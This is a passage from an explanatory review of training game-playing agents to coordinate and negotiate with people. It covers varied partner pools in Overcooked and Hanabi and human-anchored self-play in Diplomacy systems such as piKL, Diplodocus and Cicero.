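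A PSRO table can help spot near-copies, since a policy that scores almost the same as another against everyone else probably adds little variety. Starting new training runs from different random settings may add more variety than saving more copies from the same run. The clash between the two DORAs suggests this, but it also suggests that the agent could find rivals from separate runs hard to cooperate with.

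Training against a stronger rival does not necessarily produce a better player. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on six two-player games. They compared training against a random player, a copy of the model, and search programs of increasing strength. The untrained model won 57% of games against the random player and only 5% against the strongest search program. Training against the copy gave the best results in later tests against four other programs.

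The method counted a move as good if it led to a win more than half the time. A model that almost always loses therefore produces few good moves to learn from, which may explain much of the result. A model might learn more from strong opponents if the method compared moves with each other instead of with a fixed standard. Repeating the examples from games against a weak search program, until there were as many as from self-play, did not make up for their lack of variety and made the model worse.

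For games with people, the most serious gap in these methods is that their rivals all learn to maximise a score, as DORA's copies did. This is true of past copies, best responses and exploiters. Adding more of them can make the learner harder to beat but still leave it unprepared for a person who acts out of revenge or anger. To prepare it, a trainer would have to build such motives into some rivals' rewards or take them from human play.

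## Varying the partners in training

An ally's strange habits can harm an agent more than a rival's can. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent with an equilibrium strategy doesn't need to understand its rival, because the rival's odd moves can only worsen the rival's own result. An ally's odd moves can worsen the agent's result too. In Diplomacy, for example, if two allies both attack Burgundy and each counts on the other's support, neither gets in.

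Researchers therefore vary an agent's partners in training, much as they vary its rivals. Their goal is *zero-shot coordination*, which means cooperating well with a new partner without practicing together first.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most of this research uses one of two games. In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen on a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. Most studies use the same five kitchens. In one, Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a central counter and get in each other's way unless they agree on a direction.

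In Hanabi, the players build a sequence of cards in each colour. They can see everyone's cards except their own, and they use a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. The team loses a life when someone plays a wrong card. A perfect score is 25.

Players in both games share one score, so nobody has a reason to lie, hold out for a better deal or betray a partner. These games can test whether an agent understands what its partner is doing, but not whether it can agree on how to split the gains with someone who wants a larger share.

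### Self-play cooks and human cooks

In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents did poorly with people in Overcooked. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical failure. The agents had learned to use one particular pot, while people used all of them, so an agent would stand waiting for soup from its usual pot while the person filled another.

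Self-play agents also learned only part of the job. In one kitchen, they put onions in the pot but never served the soup, presumably because the copy they trained with always served it.

Self-play agents from separate training runs do just as badly with each other. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, ran each of several training methods ten times and compared how agents scored with copies of themselves and with agents from the other runs. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents scored 287 with copies and 41 with agents from other runs.

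### Fictitious co-play

DJ Strouse and colleagues proposed *fictitious co-play* in 2021 as a way to train a partner for people without any human data:

1. Train several agents by self-play, each from a different random seed.
2. Save a copy of each one early in training, halfway through and at the end.
3. Put all the saved copies in a pool and stop training them.
4. Train a new agent, the cooperator, with a partner drawn at random from the pool for each game.

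The different seeds provide different conventions, and the early copies provide partners that play badly. The partners stay fixed so that the cooperator has to do all the adapting. If both sides kept learning, they could settle on a private convention again. The pools of rivals described earlier also include old copies, but mainly to stop the agent from forgetting.

In a simple game, two players score only if they walk to the same goal, A or B. Half the partners in the training pool always go to A and half always go to B. A cooperator that heads straight for A succeeds half the time, while one that learns to watch its partner's first step and follow succeeds almost every time. But it may get stuck with a partner who also waits to follow, because it never trained with one.

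The next table shows Kang and colleagues' results for self-play and fictitious co-play in four kitchens.

| Kitchen | Self-play, with copies | Self-play, other runs | Co-play, with copies | Co-play, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 103 | 107 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 159 | 166 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 224 | 227 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 128 | 140 |

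Fictitious co-play removed the advantage of playing with a copy, but it also lowered the best score an agent could reach. Self-play agents paired with their own copies scored higher in every kitchen. An agent that must be ready for many partners can't rely on the fastest routine two copies could work out.

Strouse and colleagues also tested their agents with people in Overcooked. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated robustly with their human partners. Later teams have used fictitious co-play as a baseline in their own human trials, and several report beating it.

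### Rewarding the pool for variety

Different seeds do not guarantee different behaviour. Zhao and colleagues therefore reward the pool directly for variety. They first considered rewarding two things, how random each agent is and how much each pair of agents differs. But comparing every pair is slow in a large pool, and their measure of difference can grow without limit. They settled on a simpler quantity, which they prove is never larger than the sum of the other two. The pool is trained to maximise

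J = Σ_t E[ R(s_t, a_t) + α H(π̄(· | s_t)) ].

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t the cooks' actions and R the points they earn. E means the average over many games. The policy π̄ averages all n agents in the pool, so π̄(a | s) = [π_1(a | s) + ... + π_n(a | s)] / n. H is the *entropy* of this average, H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), which is zero if the pool always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. α sets how much variety counts compared with points.

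Each agent gets a bonus of −α log π̄(a | s) for the action it takes. The bonus is 3.0α for an action the pool takes 5% of the time and 0.7α for one it takes half the time. Agents therefore gain by doing what the others rarely do, as long as they don't lose too many points by doing it.

The formula can't tell different habits from random behaviour, however. Suppose two agents reach a fork.

| Pool | Agent 1 goes left | Agent 2 goes left | Average | Entropy |
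|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same habit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Different habits | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Both random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |

The second pool can beat the third only on points, and it may not if a random step loses few points. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, Zhao and colleagues raised the pool's entropy from 0.988 with no bonus to 1.791 with a large one. The highest possible value for six actions is log 6, or about 1.792, so the pool as a whole was choosing almost evenly among all six. With five agents, that is possible only if they act partly at random. Some agents in the team's videos behave erratically, and one throws an onion into a random spot.

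The cooperator then trains with the pool, meeting difficult partners more often. The program ranks the partners by how badly the cooperator scores with them. In the simplest version, with five partners, the weights run from 5 for the hardest to 1 for the easiest, so the cooperator meets the hardest in 5/15 (33%) of games and the easiest in 1/15 (7%). Without this weighting, it could raise its average score by doing very well with easy partners and neglecting the others.

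Zhao and colleagues tested their agent with people recruited online. Its average score across the five kitchens was higher than the averages for agents trained by self-play, fictitious co-play and two other methods, and about the same as the average for two people playing together. The self-play scores came from the 2019 trial instead of a new one, so that comparison is less reliable.

Kang and colleagues found the opposite order when they paired agents from separate runs. Maximum-entropy training scored lower than fictitious co-play in all four kitchens. The difference was largest in Forced Coordination, where maximum-entropy training scored 43 and fictitious co-play scored 140. Both results could be right, because the two tests used different partners. Together they show that a ranking of methods from one set of partners may not hold for another.

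### Removing arbitrary conventions

A trainer can also try to stop the agent from learning arbitrary conventions at all. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a method for this, *Other-Play*, in 2020. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) describes it as removing conventions that depend on a game's symmetries.

Suppose two players each choose one of ten doors and score only if they choose the same one. Nine identical red doors are worth 10 points each, and one blue door is worth 9. Two copies of an agent trained by self-play can settle on the fourth red door and score 10 every time, but a partner from another training run may have settled on the seventh. If each run picks its red door at random, agents from two different runs match one time in nine and average 1.1 points.

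Other-Play shuffles the labels of the red doors for one of the two copies before each training game. The copies can no longer agree on "the fourth red door", so choosing a red door earns 1.1 on average, and the agent learns to choose the blue door. It then scores 9 with any partner trained the same way, and probably with many people too. Hiding the seat number in the demand game had a similar effect.

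The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Other-Play rules out a convention such as "a red hint means discard your oldest card". It still allows "play a card when I hint its colour", which works for every colour.

Other-Play needs a trainer who knows which parts of the game are interchangeable, and it helps less when few of them are. Each power in Diplomacy has a different position on the map, so swapping labels would rule out few of the possible meanings of a support order. Other-Play also can't teach a convention that people happen to share. If everyone in a town always chose the fourth red door, an agent trained this way would still choose the blue one.

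### Describing partners in words

If two agents do the same job in a kitchen but walk different routes, a measure based on their individual steps would count them as different, although both need the same help from a partner. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by first having a language model describe partners in words, for example a cook who only carries onions to the pot.

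The language model writes more descriptions than needed, keeps the best, and turns each into a short program that plays the game. A second model checks whether the program's play fits the description, and an adviser model suggests corrections. The finished programs followed their descriptions in only about two thirds of test games.

The team trained cooperators with these programs and tested them in four cooperative games with scripted partners that the language model had never seen described. In Overcooked, the cooperator averaged 31.2 points with its worst partner, compared with 11.2 for the next-best method, 2.3 for maximum-entropy training and zero for fictitious co-play. But the standard deviation over five runs was 44.6, larger than the average, so some runs probably did well and others failed almost completely. In a game where two agents have to meet at one of four landmarks, the cooperator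 scored 1.41 with its worst partner, almost the same as the next-best method's 1.40.

The fictitious co-play result arose because nearly all the partners in the cooperator's pool had learned to fetch onions, so the cooperator never had to. When it met a partner who only handled plates, neither of them put onions in the pot.

Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of different behaviours in the pool while keeping its size at eight. With one or two behaviours, every cooperator failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the score with the worst partner rose sharply, to as much as 39 on average. Adding a fourth behaviour raised the average score over all partners by 34%, but further behaviours added little.

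That number is probably small because an Overcooked kitchen has few jobs. The scripted test partners also resembled PopGen's training partners more than they resembled the other methods' partners, since both were programs with a clear role. The team did not test its agents with people.

### Too many conventions for an ordinary pool

Kang and colleagues designed a game with many more conventions. Four agents start in the centre of a small grid, and each must reach a different one of four goals. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals, and all work equally well. If each training run settled on one of these at random, a pool built from ten runs would include only about eight of the 24 on average.

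Agents trained with all the methods scored between 942 and 990 when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with agents from other runs, those trained with fictitious co-play scored 236 and those trained with the maximum-entropy method scored 128.

Kang and colleagues' own method, *state blocking*, scored 957. It penalises a partner for coming near a situation chosen at random from earlier games, such as standing in a particular square. The partner has to find another way to do the task, and the cooperator learns to work with that approach. Because the blocked situation keeps changing, one partner network can produce many conventions. The program gradually stops blocking situations that are essential to the task, because the cooperator learns little from a partner that can't pick up a plate.

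When paired with agents from other runs, state blocking also scored higher than fictitious co-play in all four kitchens, with 316 points to 166 in Coordination Ring. In a trial with 40 people, it scored highest in all five kitchens and caused the fewest collisions per soup. The team tuned state blocking separately for each environment, so its lead may be somewhat exaggerated.

### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

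An agent that always cooks in the same kitchen can memorise a routine for each partner. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) prevent this by varying the kitchen as well as the partner in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their method, CECP, first trains several self-play agents across many computer-generated kitchens. A cooperator then trains with saved copies of those agents, again in changing kitchens. The cooperator also has to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which requires it to anticipate its partner's next action.

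In the team's trial, 73 people each played one game with an agent from each of six methods, in random order. CECP scored highest in both kitchens tested, and people rated it the most adaptable. It had never trained in those two kitchens, while four of the other five methods had.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) had already varied partners and kitchens together. The researchers generated 6,000 kitchens and recorded how well the learner did in them with each of its past copies. The learner then practised more often with the pairings of partner and kitchen in which it had done badly. They report better results than three earlier methods, both with imitation policies and with people.

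CECP's results cast doubt on the idea that a more varied pool makes an agent good with people. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the agents in each pool differed in their choice of action in the same situation. CECP's pool scored 0.299, slightly below fictitious co-play's 0.309. CoMeDi, a method that searches for partners who cooperate badly with those already in the pool, had the most varied pool, at 0.429, yet CECP did better with people. CECP's success is therefore more likely due to the changing kitchens and the prediction task than to the variety of its partners. However, the measure could miss differences that matter, since it compares single actions instead of whole strategies.

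### Partners with human reflexes

Simmons and colleagues varied the training partners based on human limitations. In their game, two players land a spacecraft together. One controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone.

The team gave the simulated partners reaction delays of about 140 to 190 milliseconds and a pause after each action. They also could not notice small changes in speed or tilt. Each partner had slightly different limits, taken from research on human perception and movement. The partners learned to fly under these limits, so they hesitated because of the same kind of constraint that people face.

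In a pilot study, 20 people played alone, and the team compared their play with that of the simulated partners on 22 features, such as how long they pressed each button. The distance from human play was 4.12 for partners with human limits and 7.41 for those without, while two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, partners with limits 1.62 times, and partners without them 6.12 times. But the limits made the partners less like people in some ways. For example, people and unlimited partners both used neither control 45% of the time, while limited partners did so only 31% of the time.

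Cooperators trained with the limited partners did about as well overall as cooperators trained with other pools. Averaged over four kinds of simulated partner, they scored 250.8, compared with 244.4 for fictitious co-play and 251.7 for another pool method. Agents trained with a partner that was learning at the same time scored lower, at 227.7. A trial with 100 people was planned to test whether training with more human-like partners helps with actual people.

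Even if it succeeds, it deals only with reflexes, which are just part of what makes people hard to predict. Slow reactions can ruin a landing but rarely matter in a negotiation, where the outcome depends on people's motives and expectations.

### Measuring conventions in Hanabi

A low score between two separately trained agents suggests that their conventions clash, but it doesn't identify the conventions. Fukushima and Puphal measure them more directly in Hanabi. Whenever someone plays a card, a program calculates the chance that the play will fail, using only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. If players fail less often than predicted, they probably know something beyond the literal hints. The *convention gap* is the difference between the predicted and actual failure rates, in percentage points.

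The study compared people with agents trained by *off-belief learning*. First-level agents learn to take hints literally. Agents at each later level learn to interpret the behaviour of the level below, so they can infer more from a hint.

| Players | Convention gap |
|---|---|
| Agents, level 1 | 1.57 points |
| Agents, level 5 | 21.68 points |
| People | 26.16 points |

Much of the gap at level 5 comes from one convention, playing a card as soon as the partner hints its colour. If the hints conveyed only their literal meaning, 41.1% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% did. People used this convention about as successfully.

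People also had a convention that no level of agent came close to matching, in which a hint about one card can mean that the partner should play a different one. People made 193 such plays after a colour hint, using cards that no hint had ever touched. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, the chance of failure was 69.6%, but people failed 5.7% of the time. Level 5 agents rarely made such plays and gained little from them when they did.

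The agents were skilled, with Level 5 averaging 24.16 points per game compared with 18.52 for the people. But a training pool made from all five levels would give a cooperator almost no practice with this human convention, however many copies of the agents the pool held.

The people in the study played on a website whose community teaches its conventions to newcomers, so most casual players probably don't use this convention. A positive gap also doesn't prove that a convention exists, because partners can produce one just by giving hints about playable cards.

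### Does a varied pool include people?

Zhao and colleagues prove that if some partner in the pool behaves almost exactly like a given person, a cooperator's score with that person cannot fall far below its lowest score with any partner in the pool. They expect a more varied pool to be more likely to contain such a partner, but their proof can't establish that it does.

The best evidence for varying the partners comes from human trials in the game Overcooked. Agents trained with a pool of partners did better with people than self-play agents did, although they had not been trained on human play. A kitchen has few jobs, so an agent that has practised all of them can often help a person whose exact movements it has never seen. It may be enough that one of its training partners left the same job undone.

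The Hanabi results are evidence against the assumption, because people can invent and teach conventions that agents don't find. The game with four goals shows that a pool can miss most of the conventions even when all are simple. CECP suggests that learning to adapt may matter more than having played with a similar partner before.

Many of these studies also use imitation policies as stand-ins for people, either instead of a human trial or before one. Fukushima and Puphal found that imitations of human Hanabi players kept the conventions that people share with agents but lost the ones that only people use. An agent could therefore cooperate well with an imitation and still misunderstand the person being imitated.

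None of this work shows that varied partners help in bargaining, because the players in all of these games share one score. Adapting to a partner is almost always right when the score is shared, but in a negotiation it can leave the agent worse off. In the demand game, for example, two players divide 10 units, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 10. Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of three types of partner, which always ask for 3, 5 and 7 respectively, and the agent can tell from earlier rounds which type it has met.

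| Partner asks | Agent that adapts gets | Agent that always asks for 5 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 3.3 |

Training with a pool of fixed partners rewards the agent for adapting to each one. But a person who notices that the agent gives way can ask for 7 every time, and the agent will settle for 3. The fixed partners never test how much the agent will concede, so training doesn't reward it for resisting.

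Practising more with difficult partners could make this worse. In Overcooked, a low score means the pair worked badly together. But in the demand game, the agent scores lowest with the partner who asks for 7, so it would spend most of its training learning to accommodate greedy partners.

PopGen's approach may be the easiest to extend to bargaining, because a description in words can include a motive. A trainer could ask for a partner that punishes unfair offers even when doing so leaves it worse off, or one that keeps promises only until the last round. Teiletche and colleagues used the approach only in games where both players wanted the same result.

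## Anchoring self-play to records of human play

Even a varied pool of programs may not include any that play by human conventions. Recorded games between people contain those conventions, but an agent that only copies the records also copies the players' mistakes. Researchers working on Diplomacy therefore trained agents by self-play, with a penalty for straying from a policy trained to imitate the recorded games. Nobody rates the agents' moves, and people influence the training only through those games.

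### Using a few observations to pick a convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) proposed an early version of this idea in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. They assume that the agent will join a group whose members already follow a convention and play best responses to each other. The agent can then identify the convention from a few observed moves, even if they are far too few for it to learn the whole game from. Similarly, a learner driver who sees three cars keep to the left knows which side to use and can learn the rest of driving by practice.

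The agent trains by self-play to maximise

expected reward + λ Σ log π(a | s).

The sum covers the recorded observations, each pairing a situation s with the action a that a group member took. π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy gives that action. Its logarithm is 0 if the agent is certain to take the recorded action and −4.6 if it would do so 1% of the time. The weight λ sets how much agreement with the records counts compared with reward.

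In one test, ten agents drove around a small grid to reach their goals. Separate self-play runs settled on different sides of the road, so agents from different runs got in each other's way. With a few observations of each driver, the new method learned which side to use and earned nearly as much reward as agents that had trained together. Imitation alone did not achieve this with the same observations. In another game, where cooperation was risky, the method found a convention that ordinary self-play rarely reached.

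The records have to guide training without fixing the agent's moves. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. Everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B are both equilibria. If the trainer forces one player to always choose A, the other four can still settle on B, even though the fifth would switch to B if allowed. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest shrinking λ to zero during training to avoid such false equilibria, although a fixed λ caused no obvious problems in their experiments.

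The groups in these tests consisted of programs. People make mistakes and disagree about conventions, so a handful of observations says less about them.

### SearchBot

The Diplomacy archive is large enough to train a usable imitation policy. In 2020, Gray and colleagues built SearchBot by adding a short search to one. They also trained a value network on the same human games to predict the final scores from a board position. On each turn, SearchBot does the following:

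1. It lists the moves that the imitation policy considers most probable for each player, usually five per unit. A player with six units gets 30 candidates.
2. To evaluate a combination of moves, it plays on for two or three turns with everyone following the imitation policy, then asks the value network for the likely scores.
3. It uses regret matching to compute an approximate equilibrium among the candidates, and draws its own move from the result.

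SearchBot played 116 anonymous games with people on a Diplomacy website and ranked 17th of 901 rated players. It averaged 26.6% of the score, nearly twice an even share, with a standard error of 3.2 points. It achieved this with human records and one turn of planning, without any self-play training.

The team also tested a simpler agent that expects the other six players to follow the imitation policy and picks the best reply. Against six copies of that policy, it scored 69.3%, compared with 52.7% for SearchBot. But it scored only 11.1% against six SearchBots, while one SearchBot scored 17.2% against six copies of the simpler agent. Expecting others to plan lowers an agent's score against players who don't, but protects it against players who do.

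People fall somewhere in between, and SearchBot's equilibrium does not reflect that. Once a move is a candidate, regret matching does not account for how often people make it. A move that people choose once in a hundred games can get a probability of 90% because it scores slightly better. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that searches of this kind predict expert players' moves poorly.

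### The penalty in piKL

Jacob and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called piKL, in which every player wants a high score but also wants to stay close to an anchor policy that imitates people. Player i's utility is

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here π_i is the player's policy for this turn, π_−i stands for the other players' policies, u_i is the expected score and τ_i is the anchor. The last term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

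D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)].

The divergence is zero if the policy and the anchor are identical, and it grows quickly if the policy favours moves that people almost never make. Always choosing a move that people make 70% of the time gives a divergence of 0.36, compared with 4.6 for a move they make 1% of the time. The penalty is therefore fairly small when a player drops human habits but large when it adopts very unusual moves.

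Let Q(a) be the expected score of move a, given what the others do. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one move to another must gain nothing, so Q(a) − λ log [π(a) / τ(a)] must be equal for all moves. Solving for π gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ).

The sign ∝ means the program calculates the right-hand side for each move and then divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

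Suppose people choose three moves 70%, 29% and 1% of the time, and the moves are worth 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. With λ = 0.1, the three weights are 0.70 × e¹ = 1.90, 0.29 × e² = 2.14 and 0.01 × e³ = 0.20. Dividing each weight by their sum, about 4.25, gives probabilities of 45%, 50% and 5%.

| Policy | First move | Second move | Third move | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human anchor | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.131 |
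| λ = 1 | 68% | 31% | 1% | 0.133 |
| λ = 0.1 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.160 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.300 |

A large λ leaves human play almost unchanged, and a small one gives nearly all the probability to the best move.

In a real game, the value of a move depends on what the other players do, and they are planning too. The program therefore updates every player's policy repeatedly, estimating the value of each move from the other players' average policies so far. Jacob and colleagues prove that this process reaches an equilibrium in which no player can raise its utility, after counting the penalty, by changing only its own policy.

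An agent with a moderate penalty can also predict people's moves better than one that only imitates them. The team tested this in chess with a standard search method that works roughly like a KL penalty. Adding search to the imitator raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1,100, and from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated around 1,900. Giving human habits too little weight lowered the share for the stronger group to 52.4%. At some settings, the program with search beat the imitator in more than 90% of games and still predicted people better.

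The likely reason is that good players look ahead, which imitation policies do badly. Search removes some blunders that a person would have noticed. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the imitation policy did and played much better.

### Diplodocus

To build Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the regret matching in DORA's self-play loop with a version of piKL, keeping the anchor fixed throughout training. Freezing the move proposals, as the team had done in 2021, limits which moves can appear in training games, while piKL's penalty for departing from the anchor also affects how often they appear.

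Using a single λ treats all players as equally likely to follow human habits. Diplodocus instead models each player as one of several types, from close imitators of human habits to players who care almost entirely about the score. During play, it gives equal weight to λ values of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

Many moves differ only slightly in value, as the three moves in the earlier example would if they were worth 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12.

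| Type of player | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| λ = 0.01 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| λ = 0.001 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| λ = 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Equal mix of the four | 28% | 20% | 51% |

The mix allows for both habitual and sharp players. An agent that relied on λ = 0.01 alone would be caught out by the third move 19 times in 20.

Diplodocus itself plays with λ = 0.0001, so in this example it would always choose the third move. It calculates as if the other players expect it to be an average member of the mix, because they don't know which type they are facing. On the first turn, it uses higher values of λ for everyone, including 0.01 for itself, which makes its openings more varied and humanlike.

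Several other agents correspond to different choices of the same two settings.

| λ for the other players | λ for the agent | Resulting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | Very large | Imitation policy |
| Very large | 0 | Best response to imitators, as in BRBot |
| 0 | 0 | Ordinary equilibrium search, as in DORA |
| A range of values | Very small | Diplodocus |

The team trained two versions. Diplodocus-Low learned from games in which players had λ values of 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High from games with 0.01 or 0.1.

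In the team's mixed population of programs, Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%, each with a standard error of 1 point. The next best agent, the 2021 version with frozen proposals, averaged 20%. This test may favour Diplodocus somewhat, because five of the eight programs in the population also used piKL with a range of λ values.

The results with people are similar but much less certain. In the 2022 tournament, Diplodocus-High averaged 27% and Diplodocus-Low 26%, compared with 23% for BRBot, each with a standard error of 4 points. Diplodocus-High's 4-point lead over BRBot has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the tournament can't show that anchored self-play beats a best response to imitators. The evidence against unanchored self-play is stronger, since Diplodocus-High scored 14 points more than DORA, nearly three times the standard error of the difference.

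The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of all participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo rating. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

There is also direct evidence that the penalty prevented drift. As training went on, Diplodocus-High scored increasingly well against human-like programs and, unlike DORA, remained good at predicting human moves.

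Each of the three experts who reviewed the games chose one of the two Diplodocus versions as the strongest agent, and one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. But they disagreed sharply about which version to choose. Expert 1 called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while Expert 2 called it very weak.

Their criticisms suggest that an agent can make human-like moves without handling relationships as a person would. According to Expert 3, Diplodocus-High often kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it. Expert 1 saw Diplodocus-Low reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes abandoning one before it brought any benefit. That fits Zijlstra's story of friendly signals followed by a crippling attack. The penalty compares single moves with what people do in the same position, so it does little to make an agent stay loyal to an ally over several turns.

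### Cicero adds conversation

The full game lets players talk, so an agent has to understand promises and make its own. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes how Cicero connects a language model to piKL. The team had an archive of 125,261 games, of which 40,408 contained a total of about 12.9 million messages.

Cicero goes through these steps each time it sends or receives a message:

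1. An imitation policy predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation. These predictions serve as the anchors, so a promise of support makes that support more probable.
2. piKL adjusts the predictions by considering what each player would gain by doing something else.
3. Cicero chooses its own move. It maximises the expected score plus λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003, so a move that people would make 1% of the time has to be worth about 1.4 percentage points more than one they would certainly make.
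4. It picks a move for the player it is talking to, choosing the one that helps Cicero most among those the player might plausibly make.
5. The language model writes a message that fits both planned moves.
6. Filters remove messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score.

The planned moves in step 5 are called *intents*. To train the language model to follow them, the team used another model to label the archived messages with the moves they implied. Diplomacy experts then judged sample messages in 126 situations. They found that 93% of messages were consistent with Cicero's plan when the model used the intents, compared with 76% for a version that saw neither the intents nor the board.

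The first two steps let Cicero respond to promises without assuming they will be kept. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes that England and France stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero puts the probability of an English retreat at 85% and withdraws its own fleet. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks first. If England agrees on condition that France also abandons two provinces, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving would make it too vulnerable. The system only estimates whether breaking a promise would benefit the player who made it, and no part of it tries to detect lies.

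Cicero's self-play contained no conversations, because simulating them would have taken too much computation. Instead, the team trained one anchor to predict all seven players' moves together. If two allies in the recorded human games often attacked the same province in the same turn, the anchor learned the combination, even without the messages that had arranged it.

In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose other players didn't know that an AI was taking part. It averaged 25.8% of the score, about 1.8 times an even share in a seven-player game (14.3%). Its six opponents in each game split the rest, averaging 12.4% each. Cicero ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

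### How much did Cicero's messages help?

SearchBot and Diplodocus had scored about as well in games without messages as Cicero did in games with them. Cicero may therefore have won mostly through its moves, but the players and formats differed, so these scores can't be used to measure what conversation added.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, investigated this in 24 new games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the games. That is clearly more than an even share, but Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good.

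To measure persuasion, the team asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks. An attempt succeeded if the recipient dropped the original plan and made the suggested move. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, and Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%.

The team also had seven copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, with only three copies able to send messages. The most useful kind of message, limited to the moves in the game, added an estimated 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

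This second test probably understates the value of talking with people. Copies of Cicero share the same model of how everyone plays, so they can predict each other without talking. The persuasion results are more informative, although the program that identified persuasion attempts missed about a quarter of the successful ones. Together, the results make it likely that Cicero succeeded mainly through planning.

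Cicero's design helps to explain this. It treats a message as a way to coordinate the current turn's moves and doesn't account for how it will affect the relationship later. Its planned moves also shape its messages, which keeps them fairly honest. In the 2024 games, it broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, about half the rate in messages between people. People nevertheless suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other.

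### DipLLM

In 2025, Xu and colleagues trained the language model DipLLM using piKL search, with DipNet as the anchor. The model writes orders for one unit at a time, taking its earlier orders into account, so it never has to choose among all possible combinations of orders at once.

This division was essential. A version trained to write all its orders in a single step scored 0.8% against six DipNets, compared with 29.4% for the finished agent.

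In a population of five programs, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, with standard errors of 0.3 points or less. The games had no messages, and Cicero played without its search. In a separate test where Cicero used search, DipLLM still won more than an even share of games against six copies of Cicero, so its advantage doesn't come entirely from the missing search.

Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM needed only 1.5% of the training data that Cicero used. They estimated Cicero's total from the computing hardware its team used, because the Cicero paper gives no exact number. The comparison leaves out the human games that DipNet learned from. DipLLM shows that an existing anchor can greatly reduce the data needed for later training, but somebody still has to collect the records for the anchor first. None of these tests included people.

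### When the archive is small or flawed

Few kinds of negotiation have records as extensive as the Diplomacy archive. Companies keep their contract talks private, and the outcomes often depend on facts that aren't in the transcripts.

A smaller archive may be enough if the agent needs only a hint about which convention to follow, as in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game. Half an hour of human records also helped in the driving experiments mentioned earlier. But an agent that has to predict how people react to a broken promise needs many examples of promises and reactions.

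The anchor also preserves human mistakes. This helps the agent predict people, who will make the same mistakes, but it harms the agent's own choice of moves. Using a low λ for the agent and higher ones for the other players mostly solves this. It doesn't help with a good move that people never make, because a move with an anchor probability of zero stays at zero whatever its value. Diplodocus also considers at most 30 moves per player on each turn, so it can leave out a good one.

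The records also reflect the habits of the particular people who produced them. An agent anchored to games from one website could seem odd to a group with other expectations, just as an ultimatum offer learned from the Machiguenga might seem odd to the Hadza.

### When people know which player is the bot

Diplodocus plays with a lower λ than it assumes the other players expect. This works only if those players can't tell it apart from the humans in the game.

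Suppose a neighbour is considering attacking the agent. The neighbour would gain 0.05 if the agent doesn't strike back and lose 0.05 if it does. People strike back 60% of the time, partly out of anger, while the agent strikes back only when it benefits from doing so, which is 20% of the time.

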